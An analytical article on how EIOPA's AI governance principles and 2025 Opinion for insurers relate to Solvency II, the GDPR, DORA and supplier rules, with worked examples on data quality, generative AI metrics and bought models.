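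EIOPA added that firms testing a system should assess its potential connections to other AI systems, because these connections can affect security and performance. The expert group had not covered this. For example, if an image model sends its damage estimates to a fraud model, an error in the estimates could cause the fraud model to flag honest claims. EIOPA also mentions data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

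The Opinion gives less guidance on methods than the 2021 report. It omits the group's tests of stability, its advice on stress tests and its separate approach to systems that update continuously. EIOPA does ask firms to test high-impact uses comprehensively, before and after release. AAE (2025) judged the Opinion's approach consistent with insurers' existing model risk frameworks, so large insurers may need few new procedures.

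### Measuring generative AI

The expert group wrote its chapter with prices, scores and classifications in mind. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and may give different answers to the same question. Insurance Europe argued in 2025 that firms therefore cannot directly measure the accuracy of generative AI as a percentage, whether on a test data set or through random samples. It asked EIOPA to expect metrics only "where appropriate".

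EIOPA used those words in the final text, but applied them only to fairness metrics, as the actuaries had wanted. The text gives accuracy and recall as examples, so a firm can choose other measures, but it still expects every system to have some performance metric. It gives no separate guidance for generative AI, yet the market survey that EIOPA (2025) launched that May covered only generative AI, partly because of the technology's "unique characteristics".

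Insurance Europe's objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. When a generative model extracts the total from an invoice, its answers may vary, but each is either right or wrong. An insurer could run 100 invoices through the model ten times each. If 970 of the 1,000 answers are correct, accuracy is 97%. If the model is right all ten times for only 85 of the invoices, its results are less consistent than the 97% average implies. A letter to a customer has no single correct version, so the insurer cannot measure accuracy this way, but reviewers could still count the letters that misstate the cover or invent a clause.

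Many insurers now face this problem. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers in 25 countries already used generative AI, although most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. These 347 insurers account for an estimated 80% of EU gross written premiums, according to *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), a summary by the consultancy iason. EIOPA (2026) reported in its announcement of the results that 64% of the use cases were back-office tools, such as those that extract data from invoices and medical reports, and 36% were for customers, such as chatbots. The risk insurers named most often was hallucinations, or inaccurate outputs. About half of the insurers (49%) had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023.

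Most of these insurers did not train the underlying model. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 38% give the model access to their own documents without changing it, 21% train it further on internal data, and 27% do neither. An insurer that uses a bought model unchanged cannot retrain it on different subsets of data to check its stability. It can only test the outputs, and should repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

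Agents, which carry out tasks with more autonomy, made up 84 of the 957 use cases in the survey, and most of these were at an early stage. Their errors can accumulate from step to step. If an agent handles a claim in five steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, it will complete only about 90% of claims without a mistake, assuming the errors are independent. An insurer that tests each step separately could easily overestimate how well the whole process works.

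## How do these principles relate to Solvency II, outsourcing rules and the GDPR?

Most of the expert group's demands in EIOPA's 2021 report build on older law, often law with a different purpose.

| Demand | Legal source | What that law governs | What the group adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern AI within the firm's system of controls | Solvency II, Articles 41 and 44 | Insurers' governance and risk management | Controls for each AI use case, and for intermediaries |
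| Assess the impact of each use case | Solvency II, Article 45; GDPR, Article 35 | An insurer's own risks and solvency; personal data processing that puts people at high risk | One assessment of harm to consumers and to the firm |
| Use accurate, complete and appropriate data | Solvency II, Articles 82 and 121(3); Delegated Regulation, Articles 19 and 231 | Data for technical provisions and internal models | The same tests for pricing, claims and fraud systems |
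| Protect personal data | GDPR, Article 5 | Information about identifiable people | High standards for other data that affects consumers |
| Keep records | GDPR, Article 30 | Descriptions of how a firm processes personal data | Code, training data, settings and seeds |
| Use robust systems | GDPR, Article 25; Solvency II rules on models | Data protection by design; capital and reserve calculations | Performance metrics, stability tests and fall-back plans for AI in general |
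| Take responsibility for suppliers | Solvency II, Article 49 | Outsourced functions and insurance activities | The firm's own checks on bought data, and tested exit plans |

Article 44 of the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), the main Solvency II text, requires insurers to have a risk-management system that covers underwriting, reserving and operational risk, among other areas. Insurers would build their AI controls on this system, although the group does not cite Article 44 in its data or robustness chapter.

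The EU has since amended Solvency II through *Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which applies from 30 January 2027. The directive adds cybersecurity to the operational risks in Article 44, which gives the group's advice on cyber-attacks a firmer basis in insurance law. It also lets small, simple insurers review their governance policies every five years instead of annually, unless the supervisor wants more frequent reviews, and adds economic conditions to the solvency assessment in Article 45. None of these changes is specific to AI, and Article 49 stays the same.

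### From reserves to individual customers

Solvency II's data tests cover the data used to calculate technical provisions and the capital requirement from an internal model. The group applies these tests to AI systems that price policies, assess claims or look for fraud, where errors can have different consequences.

Suppose an insurer estimates the cost of claims on 10,000 motor policies, and poor data makes half the estimates €100 too high and half €100 too low. The errors cancel out in the total, so the insurer still sets aside the right amount. If it bases premiums on the same estimates, 5,000 customers pay €100 too much. Data that is good enough for reserves may be too poor for pricing. The group borrows the phrase "no material errors" without saying whether a firm should compare an error with its total liabilities or with one customer's premium.

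The safeguards around the tests also differ. A supervisor must approve an internal model, and Article 121(3) requires the insurer to update the model's data at least once a year. A fraud model needs no such approval, and the group lets each firm decide how often to review it. Insurers that calculate their capital with the standard formula have never had to apply the internal model tests.

For pricing, the principles extend existing data requirements less than they appear to. Article 260 of the Solvency II Delegated Regulation, which EIOPA cites in its 2025 Opinion, already requires insurers to have policies on the quality and sufficiency of data for underwriting and reserving. The Opinion cites no equivalent rule for fraud detection.

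The group's list of records also has a precedent in Solvency II. Article 265 of the Delegated Regulation, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Valuation of technical provisions*, requires insurers to document their data collection, assumptions, methods and validation for technical provisions. An actuarial team could adapt these files for an AI model by adding items such as random seeds and library versions.

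Intermediaries have fewer existing rules to build on because Solvency II does not govern them. Their main EU law is the Insurance Distribution Directive, which requires them to act honestly, fairly and in their customers' best interests. Under the group's principles, a broker that uses AI to recommend policies would have to apply data tests from insurers' capital rules. Proportionality may reduce the work, but the group does not explain how a brokerage with ten employees and no actuary should judge whether its data fits "the assumptions underlying the modelling techniques".

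### Where the GDPR stops

The group bases data governance on the GDPR, which covers only personal data. The regulation's accuracy principle does not apply to a flood map or a price list for spare parts, although an error in either could raise thousands of premiums. The group therefore also asks for high standards for non-personal data whose use could affect consumers.

Accuracy under the GDPR mainly means that the facts about each person are correct. An insurer could have correct records on every driver in its training data and still have too few older drivers to price their policies well.

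Article 30 of the GDPR requires a firm to record its purposes for processing personal data, the categories of people and data involved, the recipients and, where possible, the time limits for deletion. It does not require a record of the code, hyperparameters or random seeds that an auditor needs to rebuild a model.

The GDPR is weakest as a basis for robustness. In its chapter on robustness, the group first cites Article 25, which requires firms to build data protection into their systems from the start. A pricing model could meet this requirement and still predict claims badly. The Solvency II rules on internal models and technical provisions are more relevant, but the group refers to them only in general terms there.

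### Keeping enough data without keeping too much

Under the group's completeness test, a firm should not exclude relevant data without justification, but the GDPR's data minimisation principle allows it to use only the personal data it needs. The group describes both in the same chapter without explaining how to reconcile them.

When a firm chooses its data, it can often satisfy both the principles and the GDPR, because privacy can justify leaving data out. Suppose a telematics insurer already uses speed, braking and time of day, and finds that adding exact routes would improve its predictions by 0.5%. Routes can reveal visits to a clinic or a place of worship, so the insurer could decide that the gain is too small and record its reasons. If the gain were 10%, the decision would be much harder, and the group offers no method for making it.

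Storage is more difficult because the GDPR does not allow a firm to keep data that identifies people for longer than its purpose requires, but an auditor who wants to retrain an old model needs the original data. Suppose the insurer retrains its model every quarter on the last three years of trips, and keeps each training set for five years after it replaces the model. Each trip would appear in 12 training sets, and the insurer would hold it for a little over eight years. Storing the trip once and noting which model versions used it would not shorten that period.

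Deletion can also make it impossible to reproduce a model exactly. If the insurer erases a former customer's data at her request, it can no longer retrain the model on the same records. Removing one driver among 200,000 would hardly affect anyone's premium, but the rebuilt model might differ slightly from the original. The insurer and its auditor would need to agree on how large a difference to accept.

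Replacing names with codes makes misuse harder, but the data remains personal for an insurer that can link the codes to its customers. Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but detailed trip records are hard to anonymise, and an insurer that anonymised them could no longer find the trips behind a particular premium.

The group eases the conflict by asking firms to store training data only for high-impact uses and by making an exception for records that are burdensome to keep, but it sets no retention period. An insurer could tie the period to the time customers have to bring a legal claim, which would at least give a specific reason for keeping the data that long. EIOPA's 2025 Opinion does not settle the question either. It tells firms to comply with data protection law but focuses on insurance law, which is within EIOPA's remit.

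### Bought data and models

The group says a firm should apply its own quality standards to bought data by checking it for bias and errors for as long as the firm uses it, and not rely only on the supplier's contractual promises. For high-impact uses, the group says the firm should avoid external data, including programming libraries, if the supplier reveals too little about its assumptions and methods.

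Insurers already follow a similar rule for technical provisions. Under Article 19 of the Delegated Regulation, an insurer that uses external data must know where the data comes from and how the supplier processed it. It must also be able to show that the supplier's assumptions reflect its own portfolio. The group leaves out this last condition, which would be useful for AI. A credit score that predicts claims well across a country may work poorly for an insurer whose customers are mostly retired farmers. The insurer could check this by comparing the scores with its own claims.

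For bought models, the group relies on Article 49 of Solvency II. As EIOPA's *Outsourcing*, an online copy of the article, sets out, an insurer remains fully responsible for its obligations under the directive when it outsources functions or insurance activities. It may not outsource critical or important functions in a way that:

- materially weakens its governance
- unduly increases operational risk
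- makes it harder for supervisors to monitor compliance
- undermines service to policyholders.

The insurer must also notify its supervisor before outsourcing such functions.

Not every purchase from a supplier counts as outsourcing. If a supplier scores claims on its own servers, it does work that the insurer would otherwise do, so Article 49 probably applies. If the insurer buys software and runs it itself, the article may not apply. EIOPA's 2025 Opinion avoids this question by holding firms responsible for every AI system they use, whoever developed it.

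Insurers need information from suppliers to exercise their responsibility for the systems they buy. Insurance Europe objected to the draft Opinion because buyers do not always have access to a system's training data or code, and so cannot keep records of them. It proposed that buyers take "reasonable steps" to get the relevant information from suppliers, who it said were legally required to share documentation. The AI Act imposes such duties only on providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models, which other companies can build into their own products. The supplier of a specialised tool for detecting motor fraud may be neither, so the insurer would have to secure the information by contract.

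EIOPA responded by adding a paragraph to the draft. Under the new paragraph, firms should obtain adequate information and assurances about a system's capabilities, limitations, and training and test data. If a supplier's intellectual property rights make this difficult, firms should reduce the resulting risks through contract terms, external audits, or their own due diligence tests and monitoring.

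These measures can replace only part of the missing information. Suppose an insurer tests a fraud model it has bought on 2,000 past claims whose outcomes it knows. It can measure the model's precision and recall, and compare error rates for different groups of customers. But it may not learn why the model wrongly flags one group more often. The results would also look better than they should if the insurer had contributed those claims to an industry database that the supplier used for training. An external auditor could examine the code and training data in confidence, but a small insurer may not have the bargaining power to get one.

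The Opinion is also more lenient than the 2021 report on external data. The group told firms to avoid such data for high-impact uses if it was not transparent enough, whereas EIOPA lets them compensate with other controls and does not say when they should refuse to buy it.

The group also warns against depending too heavily on one supplier, and asks firms to maintain and test exit strategies, particularly for material systems. This dependence can be hard to see, for example when an insurer buys a chatbot and a claims tool from two companies that use the same underlying model. One outage could then stop both tools. EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) lists such concentration as a risk, because relatively few companies provide the underlying technology.

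### What DORA requires of technology contracts

In 2021 the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) was still a proposal, and the group noted only that it would bring new rules on resilience and IT security. DORA has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers most insurers and large intermediaries but exempts small and medium-sized intermediaries.

DORA applies to contracts for information and communications technology (ICT) services, meaning digital and data services that a firm receives on an ongoing basis. It requires some terms in every such contract and others only if the service supports a critical or important function, which for many insurers would include claims handling. The table shows the main terms for an insurer that sends its claims to a supplier's fraud model.

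| Contract term | Contracts | What it means for the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the service and service levels | All | The supplier commits to scoring claims within a set time |
| Locations of the service and data | All | The insurer knows in which countries its claims data is |
| Access to data and its return | All | The insurer gets its data back if the supplier fails or the contract ends |
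| Help with incidents | All | The supplier helps after a breach, free or at a price agreed beforehand |
| Precise performance targets | Critical or important functions | The insurer can act quickly if the service misses them |
| Access, inspection and audit rights | Critical or important functions | The insurer or its auditor can examine the supplier's controls |
| Contingency plans | Critical or important functions | The supplier prepares for outages and tests its plans |
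| Transition period | Critical or important functions | The supplier keeps scoring claims while the insurer changes systems |

DORA also turns much of the group's advice on supplier dependence into law. Before signing a contract for a critical or important function, a firm must consider how easily it could replace the supplier and whether it already has other contracts with the same or closely connected companies. It also needs a tested exit plan. European supervisory authorities can directly oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical to the financial sector.

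But DORA deals mainly with the security and continuity of a service. A contract could contain every term in the table and still lack a target for precision or recall, or a right for the insurer to see the training data. The insurer also doesn't get the model when it gets its data back. If a customer disputes an old fraud score after the insurer has changed suppliers, the insurer can rerun the score only if it negotiated continued access to the old version of the model.

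One-off data purchases and free software libraries probably fall outside these contract rules, because the firm receives no ongoing service. The group's advice that firms do their own quality checks is still useful in these cases.

### New duties or an interpretation of old ones?

Insurance Europe doubted EIOPA's claim that the Opinion creates no new requirements. In its response to the draft, it argued that the repeated use of "should" could turn expectations into obligations, and asked EIOPA to delete anything that existing law did not explicitly cover, or to label it as a suggestion. The actuaries' association, AAE, was more favourable, writing that the draft avoided "introducing unnecessary additional requirements".

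Insurance Europe's test is too strict. Solvency II, for example, does not mention model drift, but it requires an effective system of governance. An insurer that never checks whether its pricing model still works would struggle to meet that requirement. Supervisors have to interpret general terms whenever firms adopt a new technology.

EIOPA's position on record keeping is less convincing. The Opinion bases it on two provisions, one requiring insurers to keep orderly records of their business and internal organisation, and the other requiring documentation of how firms approve new insurance products. Neither applies to a broker that uses AI to recommend other companies' policies, because the broker is not an insurer and designs no products. The Opinion still expects intermediaries to keep records of their training data and modelling methods.

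According to DLA Piper, EIOPA said in its response to the consultation that its references to Solvency II, DORA and the Insurance Distribution Directive do not change who is subject to those laws, but that firms outside them must still apply principles such as data governance proportionately. For those firms, EIOPA is doing more than interpreting the laws it cites.

In the draft Opinion, EIOPA wrote that firms "shall" develop measures that "ensure" responsible use of AI. It softened this in the final version, where firms "should" develop measures that "aim to ensure" responsible use. It also added that the Opinion does not alter the scope of existing insurance law. Insurance Europe had asked EIOPA to separate legal requirements from recommendations point by point, but EIOPA did not.

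In its impact assessment, EIOPA expected compliance costs to be limited because firms already have to follow insurance law. It also accepted that some firms might have to delay using AI until they had developed suitable controls. Those firms may have been failing to meet existing duties, so such delays would not prove that the Opinion creates new ones.

A supervisor cannot penalise a firm merely for departing from the Opinion; it would have to show that the firm had broken a binding law. But it may use the Opinion to judge whether the firm's governance is adequate, and ask the firm to justify a different approach. A large insurer with actuaries and established model controls can probably justify one more easily than a small broker can. The pressure to follow the Opinion will also vary between countries, because each firm must comply with the framework its national supervisor applies.
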